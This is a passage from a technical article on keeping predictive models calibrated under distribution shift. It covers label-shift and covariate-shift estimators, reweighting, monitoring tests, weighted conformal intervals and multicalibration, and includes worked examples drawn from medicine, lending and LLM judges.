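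They also run a second test on the inputs alone. If only the main test raises an alarm, they diagnose concept shift. If both do, they diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. This diagnosis can be wrong. If a hospital adopts a new operation in the same month it starts admitting older patients, both tests may raise an alarm, and the method would attribute the whole change to the patients' ages. Poorly estimated weights can also set off the main test.

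The next table shows how many outcomes each approach needed, on average, to detect simulated concept shifts. The first two columns are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. The last two are for tests that average at most one false alarm per 20,000 outcomes.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Tracking the loss | Weighted martingale, occasional false alarms | Tracking the loss, occasional false alarms |
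|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee but had little or no advantage on two of the three datasets under the looser one. (Early versions of the paper left out a condition that the theory needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and it holds in the setting of their experiments.)

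Conformal tests compare new cases with old ones, not predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. They cannot detect overconfidence that was present from the start and has not changed, so they suit a model whose calibration the team has already checked.

### Late outcomes

No test can raise an alarm before the outcomes are known. Suppose a hospital admits 20 patients a day and predicts whether each will die within 30 days. If the death rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the 67 outcomes that the betting test needs come from just over three days of admissions. But those outcomes aren't known until a month later, when the hospital has already made predictions for about 670 patients.

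Some outcomes also become known sooner than others. A death on the third day is known that day, while survival takes 30 days to confirm. A hospital that counted outcomes as soon as it knew them would record only deaths in its first month of monitoring. It should wait to count each patient's outcome until that patient's 30 days are over, even if the patient dies early.

When forecasts overlap, their errors can come in runs even if the forecasts are calibrated. Three-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday can both miss the same storm, and the Tuesday forecast is issued before anyone knows that Monday's was wrong. Multiplying the likelihood ratios day by day is then no longer equivalent to making a series of fair bets.

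For forecasts that look $h$ days ahead, Arnold and colleagues divide the days among $h$ gamblers. Each gambler bets only on every $h$-th day, so she knows the result of her last bet before placing the next. The researchers monitor the gamblers' average wealth, but a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees an error rate of 5%. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the corrected threshold as $e\log(h)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $e\approx2.72$. For three-day forecasts and an error rate of 5%, this is about 60. Detection becomes considerably slower because the threshold is higher and each gambler sees only a third of the outcomes.

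### Outcomes known for only some cases

A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan. If it lends to every applicant whose predicted risk is below 15% and to no one else, the outcomes of those loans are a fair test of the predictions below 15%, but they provide no information about applicants with higher predicted risk.

Loan officers often use other information as well. Suppose a model is calibrated for applicants with a stated risk of 20%, half of whom have a true risk of 10% and half 30%. If officers identify the riskier half in interviews and refuse them, the bank will observe a default rate of 10%. A monitoring test would then raise a false alarm, and a team that recalibrated on the granted loans would understate the risk of future applicants by half. The test can also miss a real loss of calibration. If the true risks double to 20% and 60% and officers still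 refuse the riskier half, the granted loans will default at the stated rate of 20%, although the average risk of all applicants is now 40%.

The bank can avoid both errors if it knows the probability $e_i$ that it would observe the outcome of case $i$, and if that probability is never zero. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the outcome $y_i$ is known and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{o_i\,y_i}{e_i}$$

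is an unbiased estimate of the default rate among all $n$ applicants. For instance, the bank could grant a random 5% of the loans that it would otherwise refuse and count each of them 20 times. This costs money when those borrowers default, and the large weights make the estimate noisy.

Random selection is easier when outcomes are missing because they are expensive to collect, as when a specialist has to examine each image. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the loss-tracking method to this case. It uses a second model to guess the missing outcomes and the few known outcomes to correct for that model's mistakes. For example, a classifier might have an error rate of 8% when judged by guessed outcomes on 9,800 images. On another 200 images with known outcomes, its error rate is 7% by the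 guessed outcomes and 11% by the known ones. The guesses understated the error rate by 4 points on those 200 images, so the estimate for all images is $8\%+4\%=12\%$.

The limit on false alarms holds however bad the guesses are, and good guesses make the estimate more precise. But the cases with known outcomes have to be a random sample of current cases. Granted loans are not a random sample of loan applications, and the correction may be quite different in size for accepted and rejected applicants.

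### Opposite errors in two groups

A team that checks only whether a model is correct on average, which Bedford and colleagues call calibration-in-the-large, can miss a loss of calibration even if it collects every outcome. For example, a model might correctly give a 20% risk to two equally common groups of patients. If the risk then falls to 10% in the first group and rises to 30% in the second, the overall rate is still 20%, so the check shows no error. A calibration curve doesn't show one either, because both groups have the same predicted risk.

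Testing each group separately would detect both changes. With the right bets, the betting test needs about 82 outcomes to detect the change in the first group and 106 in the second. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the team can give each group its own gambler and raise the alarm when the gamblers' average wealth reaches 20. If there are ten groups and only one gambler is winning, her wealth has to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes about 77% more outcomes from her group.

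Changes in small groups still take a long time to detect. If the risk rises from 20% to 30% in one of the ten groups, and that group makes up 5% of patients, the alarm comes after about 3,760 patients. The team also has to choose the groups in advance, and it may not have recorded the characteristic needed to define them.

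## Correcting for a change in how common the outcome is

When outcomes arrive late or never, a team that assumes label shift can still correct its predictions. It estimates the new base rate from the new cases' inputs, then applies the earlier odds formula to each prediction. The formula is exact if the predictor was calibrated on the old data, so most of the difficulty is in estimating the base rate.

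### Counting flagged cases

Suppose a classifier flags cases whose score is above some threshold. Under label shift, it flags the same share of cases with the outcome as before (the true-positive rate, TPR) and the same share of cases without it (the false-positive rate, FPR). If the new base rate is $\pi'$, the share of all new cases that it flags is

$$F=\pi'\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi')\,\mathrm{FPR},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi'=\frac{F-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

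The team measures the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on held-out old cases, and the fraction of cases flagged, $F$, on the new ones. If the TPR is 80%, the FPR is 10% and $F$ is 24%, the base rate among the new cases is $(0.24-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=20\%$.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed this estimator for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and later learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. In their example, a pneumonia model was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, but they suspect that more have pneumonia, because the model still relies on the old base rate. If its TPR is 50% and its FPR is 0.05%, the formula gives a prevalence of 9.9%.

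The estimator needs a classifier that separates the two groups, but the classifier doesn't have to be accurate or give calibrated probabilities. With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 40%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the base rate. If the true base rate is 20%, 1,000 new cases give a standard error of 1.9 points with the better classifier and 15.6 points with the worse one. Counting the actual outcomes of 1,000 cases would give 1.3 points. The 1,000 unlabelled cases therefore give the same precision as about 430 labelled cases with the better classifier and about 7 with the worse one, even if the team knows the TPR and FPR exactly.

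With several classes, the two rates become a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of old cases that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of new cases assigned to class $i$, and $w_j$ the new frequency of class $j$ divided by its old frequency. Then $\mu=Cw$, and inverting the matrix gives the weights. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimate $\hat w$ very probably satisfies

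$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

for $n$ old cases, $m$ new cases, $k$ classes and a constant $c$. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $C$, which is zero if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. A developer can then merge those classes and estimate their combined frequency. The first term does not shrink as new cases accumulate, so a million new cases can't make up for a confusion matrix estimated from too few old ones.

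A rare class may never be the classifier's top choice, which also makes the matrix impossible to invert. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting flags often solves this. As shown earlier, when the base rate changes, the average prediction of a calibrated two-class predictor moves by only a fraction of that change. Dividing the movement in the average prediction by this fraction therefore gives the change in the base rate. If the fraction is 0.2 and the average prediction has risen from 10% to 12%, the base rate has risen by $2/0.2=10$ points, to 20%.

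### Alternating between predictions and base rate

The other main estimator comes from the 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues that popularised the odds formula. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) method, which fills in missing information using its current estimate and then re-estimates. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe its steps. Starting from $\pi_0=\pi$, the old base rate, it repeats two of them:

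1. Adjust the prediction $p_i$ for each new case as if the current estimate $\pi_t$ were the true base rate:
$$p_i^{(t)}=\frac{p_i\,\pi_t/\pi}{p_i\,\pi_t/\pi+(1-p_i)(1-\pi_t)/(1-\pi)}.$$
2. Take the average of the adjusted predictions as the next estimate:
$$\pi_{t+1}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_i^{(t)}.$$

In the influenza example, the old base rate was 50%, and the model gives a risk of 80% with fever and 20% without. The share of patients with a fever has fallen to 32%, so the average prediction is $0.32\times80\%+0.68\times20\%=39\%$. Adjusting the predictions to a base rate of 39% lowers them to 72% and 14%, which average 33%. The next estimates of the base rate are 28%, 26% and 24%, and after ten rounds the estimate is within a point of the correct 20%. At 20%, the adjusted risks are 50% and 6%, which again average 20%, so the procedure stops.

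The stopping point is the maximum likelihood estimate, the base rate under which the new inputs are most probable. It maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\log\left(\pi'\,\frac{p_i}{\pi}+(1-\pi')\,\frac{1-p_i}{1-\pi}\right).$$

Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of $\pi'$, so the sum is concave and has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck. Alexandari and colleagues prove this for any number of classes.

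The ratios $p_i/\pi$ and $(1-p_i)/(1-\pi)$ represent how much more common an input is among cases with and without the outcome, respectively, than among all old cases. They are wrong if the predictor was already miscalibrated on the old data. Suppose an overconfident influenza model gives a risk of 90% for patients with fever and 10% for those without, when the true risks were 80% and 20%. If 32% of new patients have a fever, EM estimates a base rate of 27.5% instead of the correct 20%. The confusion matrix still gives 20%, because it uses the measured rates of fever in each group rather than the model's probabilities.

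If the predictions are too high or too low on average, EM can estimate a change in the base rate when there was none. If 10% of the old cases had the outcome but the predictions averaged 12%, the first round on similar new cases moves the estimate from 10% to 12%, and later rounds move it further. Alexandari and colleagues prevent this by using the average prediction on held-out old cases as the old base rate.

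### Comparing the two estimators

Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with strong simulated label shifts. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated class weights, in ten-thousandths, with 8,000 old and 8,000 new images. The confusion-matrix method is the version that averages probabilities.

| Recalibration on old data | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
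| None | 79.5 | 9.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 69.3 | 9.1 |
| Temperature scaling with an offset for each class | 2.2 | 10.4 |

Without recalibration, EM's error was almost nine times as large as the confusion matrix's. With the right recalibration, it was about a fifth as large. Temperature scaling alone barely helped, because a single temperature can leave a class's average probability above or below its actual frequency. Adding an offset for each class removes most of this bias. (With two classes, the result is Platt scaling.)

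One experiment used photographs of retinas and raised the share of healthy ones from 73% in the original data to 90%. Correcting the predictions with EM improved accuracy by 1.6 points without recalibration and by 3.7 points with recalibration that used the offsets and 1,500 old images.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* why EM can be much more accurate than inverting the confusion matrix. Each prediction can be replaced with the frequency of the outcome among old cases that the classifier put in the same class. The new predictions are calibrated by construction, but they no longer distinguish a case just above the threshold from one that is almost certain. Running EM on them gave about the same accuracy as inverting the confusion matrix, so EM's advantage comes from using the detail in the scores, not from maximising a likelihood. When the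 researchers sorted simulated predictions into finer bins, the error fell.

They also split EM's error into two parts. One comes from having a limited number of new cases and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The other is at most proportional to the calibration error on the old data, and adding new cases doesn't reduce it. For several classes, the guarantee requires the whole list of class probabilities to be calibrated together, which is stricter than calibrating each class separately.

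EM isn't always the best choice. Alexandari and colleagues compared methods on 10,000 photographs from 100 classes, with a mild shift. A version of the confusion-matrix method that pulls the weights towards 1 had an error of 0.073, against 0.088 for EM with offsets. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a newer estimator and reports consistently better results than EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, though both are small benchmarks and the shifts were simulated.

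Either estimate of the base rate can go into the odds formula, but the formula still requires calibrated predictions. A team that estimates the base rate from the confusion matrix because its predictor is miscalibrated should therefore recalibrate on old data before applying the formula. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier on old cases weighted by $\hat w$, with any negative weights set to zero. Alexandari and colleagues avoid this because weighted retraining has worked less well than expected for deep networks.

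Correcting with a poor estimate of the base rate can be worse than not correcting. Suppose the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, so a stated 30% should become 49%. An estimate of 22% would give 52%, which is close enough for most purposes. With the weak classifier, a one-point error in the flagged share could produce an estimate of 30%, which would turn the stated 30% into 62%. If the base rate had not changed, the same error could turn a correct 30% into 49%. When shifts are occasional, Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier only after a test has detected one.

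### Base rates that keep moving

Influenza rises and falls every winter, so a team that estimates its base rate has to decide how far back to look. In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that each new case gives an unbiased estimate of the current base rate. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, a flagged case gives $(1-0.1)/0.7=129\%$ and an unflagged one gives $(0-0.1)/0.7=-14\%$. Neither is a possible base rate, but if 24% of cases are flagged, the estimates average 20%. Averaging the latest 100 cases gives a standard error of 6.1 points. Averaging the latest 10,000 reduces it to 0.6 points, but the resulting estimate may be long out of date.

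Wu and colleagues compared several ways of using these estimates. One averages all the estimates since deployment, and another averages only those in a recent window. A third, online gradient descent, adjusts the class weights slightly after each case to lower the estimated error rate. They tested the methods on 100,000 CIFAR-10 images in which the most common class, at 55%, changed from dogs to cats, either gradually or back and forth. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. "Best fixed weights" means the single set of weights that would have worked best over the whole run, which can be known only afterward.

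| Method | Gradual change | Switch every 100 images | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Best fixed weights | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Average of all estimates | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Latest 100 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Latest 1,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Latest 10,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Gradient descent | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

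A window works well when it is much shorter than the time between switches. It does worst when it is as long as that time, because right after each switch it contains only images from the previous phase, and it finishes filling with images from the current phase just as the next switch comes. Gradient descent was never the best method by a wide margin, but it never did badly.

The results were less impressive on a real sequence of 58,437 computer science preprints, which the classifier sorted into 23 subjects. Without correction, it misclassified 27.2% of them. Averaging all estimates lowered the error to 25.6%, and gradient descent lowered it to 25.5% or 25.7%, depending on how it calculated its steps. A window of 100 papers raised the error to 30.1%, probably because 100 papers are too few to estimate the frequencies of 23 subjects well.

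For gradient descent, Wu and colleagues prove that the average error rate over $T$ cases exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most $L\sqrt{2/T}$ in expectation, where $L$ is the largest possible size of an estimated gradient. The proof assumes that the error rate is a convex function of the weights, which they found to be approximately true. But fixed weights are an easy standard to meet if the base rate swings between summer and winter. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) and *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) instead compare their methods with the best choice at each moment. Baby and colleagues' method achieves the optimal rate by this standard without requiring advance knowledge of how much the base rate will move, and it often improved accuracy by 1–3%.

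All these experiments measured the classifier's accuracy, not its calibration. Averaging the per-case estimates gives an estimate of the base rate, which can be used directly in the odds formula. Gradient descent chooses weights to reduce errors, and those weights may produce miscalibrated probabilities even when they produce good decisions.

### Estimating calibration error without new outcomes

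Under label shift, a team can also estimate how miscalibrated a predictor is on the new cases by reweighting the old ones. If the base rate has risen from 10% to 20%, each old case with the outcome counts $0.2/0.1=2$ times and each one without it counts $0.8/0.9=0.89$ times. Suppose that 1,000 held-out old cases had stated probabilities close to 30%, and that 300 of them had the outcome. After reweighting, the estimated frequency of the outcome in this bin is

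$$\frac{2\times300}{2\times300+0.89\times700}=49\%,$$

so the predictor is now about 19 points too low there. The weighted number of cases, about 1,220, shows how common the bin has become. Repeating the calculation for every bin and averaging the gaps gives an estimate of the new ECE.

The calculation works even if the predictor wasn't calibrated before the shift. If the outcome had occurred in 350 of the 1,000 old cases, the estimate would have been 55%, which includes both the old error and the effect of the shift. A team can therefore correct both errors together by fitting a new recalibration map to the weighted old cases. It can also check the corrected predictions on held-out old cases before using them.

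However, this check cannot detect whether the label shift assumption is wrong, because the weights depend on that assumption. An error in the estimated base rate also affects both the correction and the check, so the corrected predictions can appear calibrated when they are not.

### Testing the assumption

Correcting for label shift when the data have changed in some other way can make a good predictor badly miscalibrated. If the shift in the influenza example was a covariate shift, the corrected risk for patients with a fever is 30 points too low. The heart surgery score's average prediction rose while mortality fell, so the correction would have raised risks that were already too high.

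A change in the FPR or TPR can sometimes be detected without knowing the outcomes. A classifier with an FPR of 10% and a higher TPR should flag at least 10% of cases, whatever the base rate. If it flags only 8%, the formula gives a base rate of −3%. With 100 new cases, the shortfall could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it would be strong evidence that the FPR has changed.

Another check is to see whether different inputs imply the same base rate. A single yes-or-no input, such as fever, provides little test, because a whole range of fever rates would each match some base rate. Suppose the clinic also knows that, before the change, 70% of patients with influenza and 30% of the others had a cough. If the base rate has fallen to 20%, as the fever data imply, 38% of patients should now have a cough. If 50% do, the cough data imply that the base rate is still 50%, and label shift cannot explain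 both the fever and cough data. Perhaps more patients now take medicine for their fever before they arrive.

Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check. It weights the old cases by the estimated $\hat w$ and compares their averages on many input features with those of the new cases. Under label shift, any differences should be small enough to be explained by sampling error and the error in $\hat w$. A large difference is evidence against label shift, but a small one doesn't prove it, since the risks can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

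### Answering fewer cases

Some systems answer only when they are confident enough and pass the rest to a person. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such systems respond to different shifts. Their classifiers identified what users of a virtual assistant wanted. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the assistant's functions. The researchers used old cases to choose a confidence threshold intended to keep precision, the share of answers that are right, at 90% or more.

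They then raised the share of out-of-scope requests from about 6% in the original evaluation data to 30%. The table compares the results from the old threshold with those from thresholds chosen after reweighting the old cases.

| Threshold | Precision | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 75.3% | Not stated |
| Reweighted with the exact class frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighted with estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

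When out-of-scope requests become more common, they make up more of the cases at a given confidence, so the threshold has to rise to maintain precision. Reweighting with the exact weights restored precision, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Weights estimated with a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones corrected too little and left precision below the target.

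In a second experiment, the researchers kept the inputs the same and turned some confident, correct answers into errors. The weights could not correct for this change, known as concept shift, because the old and new inputs had the same distribution. When the researchers changed 5% of such answers, choosing the threshold again with new outcomes restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of cases. When they changed 10%, no threshold passed the test, so the system answered nothing.

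Waiting for an alarm would not have solved the problem either. When 2.5% of the confident answers had become wrong, a monitor that checked the outcomes of 5% of cases detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs. The runs simulated changes to one dataset, so the detection rate will differ elsewhere.

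## Correcting for a change in the inputs

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the risk for each kind of case stays the same, so old outcomes can still be used to estimate that risk. A team can correct for the new mix by giving some old cases more weight than others, as under label shift, but the weights depend on the inputs instead of the outcome.

### Reweighting old cases

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the frequencies of the inputs $x$ in the old and new data. The importance weight is $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. For any recalibration map $g$ and any loss $\ell$, covariate shift implies

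$$E_Q[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)]=E_P[w(X)\,\ell(g(f(X)),Y)].$$

The map with the lowest weighted loss on the old data is therefore also the best map for the new data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Mix equal numbers of old and new cases, and train a second classifier to tell them apart by their inputs.
2. If this classifier gives an old case a probability $c$ of being new, set the weight of that case to $c/(1-c)$.
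3. Refit the recalibration map on held-out old cases, multiplying each case's loss by its weight.
4. Check the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which estimates how many unweighted cases would be equally informative.

In the earlier two-group example, half of the old patients had a risk of 10% and half had a risk of 50%, and the high-risk group then grew to 80%. The second classifier should give low-risk patients a 29% probability of being new and high-risk patients 62%, so their weights are 0.4 and 1.6. The weighted frequency of the outcome is

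$$\frac{0.4\times10\%+1.6\times50\%}{0.4+1.6}=42\%,$$

so the refitted map replaces the predictor's 30% with the correct 42%. The effective sample size is $1/(0.5\times0.4^2+0.5\times1.6^2)=73.5\%$ of the actual one.

The second classifier has to use the inputs, because weights based only on the predictor's constant output of 30% would all be 1. The second classifier also has to be calibrated. If it were overconfident and gave 14% and 72% instead of 29% and 62%, the weights would be 0.16 and 2.6, and the corrected risk would be 48%.

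### Rare and missing cases

If the high-risk group had made up only 1% of the old data, each high-risk case would get a weight of 80, and the 10,000 old cases would have an effective sample size of about 156. The estimate of 42% would depend almost entirely on 100 high-risk patients and have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Large weights also magnify errors in the second classifier. Park, Bastani and colleagues bound the calibration error on the new data in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020). One term in the bound is the second classifier's excess error multiplied by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. The multiplier is about 46 when $U$ is 1.6 and 43 million when $U$ is 80. With weights as large as 80, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, though the actual error may be far below it.

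Reweighting doesn't help if the old data contain no high-risk patients. All the old cases are then low-risk and get the same weight, so the estimate stays at 10% even though the true rate is 42%. Any other estimate for the missing group has to come from an assumption about how risk varies between groups.

The weights are all equal here, so the effective sample size is 100% and doesn't reveal the problem. The problem can be detected from the second classifier's AUC, which is 0.9, compared with 0.65 in the original example. A high AUC combined with a high effective sample size suggests that the old and new cases barely overlap.

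### Weighted recalibration in experiments

Park and colleagues tested weighted temperature scaling on networks trained on one collection of images and used on another. They also tried it after adding a layer trained to make the features of old and new images indistinguishable, which should keep the weights small. The table shows the ECE on the new images. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the last row covers pictures of office objects.

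| Old data → new data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Weighted | Weighted, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Camera → online shop | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

Weights alone greatly improved calibration in the first row but made it worse than ordinary temperature scaling did in two others. Few MNIST digits resemble house numbers, so most of the weights in that test were near zero, and the result depended on a handful of images. The ECE in that test had a standard deviation of 9 points over ten runs. In the last row, the temperature fitted to old images raised the network's mean confidence to about 96%, while its accuracy was 30%.

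Matching the features gave better results in every row except the first, but it also assumes that a given feature indicates the same objects in both collections. Two collections can have the same distribution of features even when this assumption is false.

Another way to control large weights is to shrink them. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example where the high-risk group was 1% of the old data, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ makes the estimated risk more stable by increasing the effective sample size from 156 to about 2,860. But it also makes the estimate much less accurate, moving it from 42% to 17%.

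Wang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the temperature together to minimise the weighted ECE on the old data, and adjust the ECE estimate to reduce its variance. Minimising the weighted ECE is a questionable way to choose $\lambda$, because it favours weights that make the model look calibrated. Still, the method did well in their tests. On photographs, drawings and clip art of household objects, the average ECE was 26.8% without recalibration, 16.8% with ordinary temperature scaling and 13.5% with their method. Park and colleagues' method gave 19.8%, which is worse than ordinary temperature scaling, which uses no weights. On product reviews, the average ECE was 9.2% with ordinary temperature scaling and 5.9% with Wang and colleagues' method.

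A temperature fitted to outcomes from the new data did much better than any of these, with 6.2% on the images and 2.2% on the reviews.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 such judges for the probability that an answer was correct, then tested whether recalibration on one task carried over to another. The eight tasks included mathematics, programming and summarising. The table covers the main 448 transfers, which used eight small open models as judges. The average Brier score before recalibration was 0.414.

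| Recalibration | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Weighted Platt scaling on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| EM correction for label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on all other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 outcomes from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

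The weights made no difference. The classifier that estimated them separated old questions from new ones almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.0, but the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. This is the pattern to expect when the old and new cases barely overlap. (With so few questions and thousands of possible word features, overfitting could explain part of the high AUC.)

Afrin and Shihab also tested their weighting method on data simulated with a strong covariate shift, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as exact weights did. Under a mild shift it had almost no effect, because the unweighted map already fitted both the old and the new scores.

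Most of the improvement from temperature scaling probably came from pulling the judges' overconfident answers towards 50%. A judge that always answered "50%" would have a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than the 0.243 reached by the best method in the table. Some stronger judges started with better probabilities, and Platt scaling fitted on another task made those worse on average. For one of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on 16 outcomes from the new task lowered the Brier score by 0.052 and never made it worse, though the test was small.

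The audit also tested the difference between two tasks in the share of correct answers as a possible warning sign. This difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the effect of Platt scaling (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), which fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. A formal test based on the difference detected only 13% of badly calibrated transfers, even with 1,024 outcomes per task. Using 16 of those outcomes to fit a temperature would be more useful.

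### Weighted prediction sets

A team may prefer a range of likely outcomes to a single probability. The standard conformal method builds prediction intervals with 90% coverage by measuring a model's errors on held-out cases and extending each new prediction in both directions by roughly the 90th percentile of those errors. Under covariate shift, coverage falls below 90% if the new cases are of kinds on which the model makes larger errors.

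Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the coverage guarantee by using a weighted percentile of the old errors, where each error counts in proportion to its importance weight. The new case's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it the new case's weight. If the weights are exact, the intervals contain the true value for at least 90% of new cases on average, whatever the model.

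A test of this method used measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, with 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after a simulated shift. With exact weights, coverage rose to 90.8%, but it varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller.

When relevant old data are scarce, the weighted method gives very wide intervals. In the example where the high-risk group was 1% of the old data, a new high-risk patient has a weight of 80. With fewer than about 720 old cases, that weight is more than 10% of the total, so the weighted 90th percentile is infinite and the interval includes every possible value. A doctor can't use such an interval, but it shows that the data are insufficient, whereas a recalibrated probability would still look precise.

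The guarantee holds on average over all new cases, so coverage can be below 90% in some groups. It also requires that the new distribution not depend on the old data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. A system that uses past results to choose its next cases would violate this condition.

### Old outcomes that are themselves selective

Weighting assumes that the old outcomes are representative of each kind of case. Hospitals often know an outcome only if a doctor ordered a test, the same problem as the bank that sees defaults only on the loans it grants. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's average loss at a new hospital when both problems occur together. If $D=1$ means that the outcome is known, $e(X)$ is the probability of this given the inputs, and $L$ is the loss, the average loss at the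 new hospital is

$$E_P\!\left[w(X)\,\frac{D}{e(X)}\,L\right].$$

If doctors in the two-group example tested every low-risk patient but only a quarter of the high-risk ones, each tested high-risk patient would have a weight of $1.6/0.25=6.4$, and the effective sample size would fall from 73.5% to 19% of the old cases.

To reduce this noise, Ulichney and Coston train a model to predict the loss from the inputs and average its predictions over the new hospital's patients. They then use the weighted old cases only to correct errors in those predictions. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the predicted losses, so a 10% error in the weights adds little bias if the predicted losses are nearly right.

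The method was tested on intensive care records from several US hospitals. With real patients and simulated outcomes, it had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly biased. With real blood test results for a marker of heart failure, ignoring the change in patients gave much lower error estimates at two of the hospitals. The true errors there are unknown because not all patients were tested.

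The method requires that testing decisions depend only on recorded inputs. In simulations, every method became biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, and also under concept shift.

The experiments measured absolute error, which is a poor choice for checking calibration. If the true risk is 30%, the expected absolute error is lowest when the model gives a risk of 0%. The method works with any loss, so a team should use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score instead.

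### Preparing before deployment

All these corrections need inputs from the new cases. A team can also prepare for shifts it has not yet seen. An ensemble, for example, lowered calibration error on damaged images in the 2019 tests, but ensembles do not guarantee this improvement.

Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups, does come with one. Suppose that on the old data a predictor satisfies

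$$E_P[h(X)(Y-f(X))]=0$$

for every function $h$ in some collection. If the importance weight $w$ is one of these functions, then

$$E_Q[Y-f(X)]=E_P[w(X)(Y-f(X))]=0,$$

so the average prediction equals the new base rate. The developer doesn't need to know which function in the collection will turn out to be the weight.

This is the core of the 2022 result by Kim and colleagues. As *HappyMap* (2023) describes it, the predictor gives a good estimate for an unseen population if the true weight is in the collection. Otherwise, its estimate is competitive with the best that any weight in the collection could give. *Multi-CATE* (2024) likewise describes the claim as being about the average outcome. An accurate average is weaker than calibration at each stated probability, and the condition above is also weaker than multicalibration. For calibration at each stated probability $s$, the weighted error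 has to be zero among the cases that receive it:

$$E_P[w(X)(Y-s)\mid f(X)=s]=0.$$

Multicalibration ensures this for every weight in the collection. *Multicalibration Boosting* also proves that a form of multicalibration carries over to the new population.

In the two-group example, the collection needs only two functions. One is 1 for low-risk patients and 0 for the rest, and the other is the reverse. The weight for any mix of the groups is a combination of these two. A predictor that gives 10% for low-risk patients and 50% for the rest satisfies the condition for both functions.

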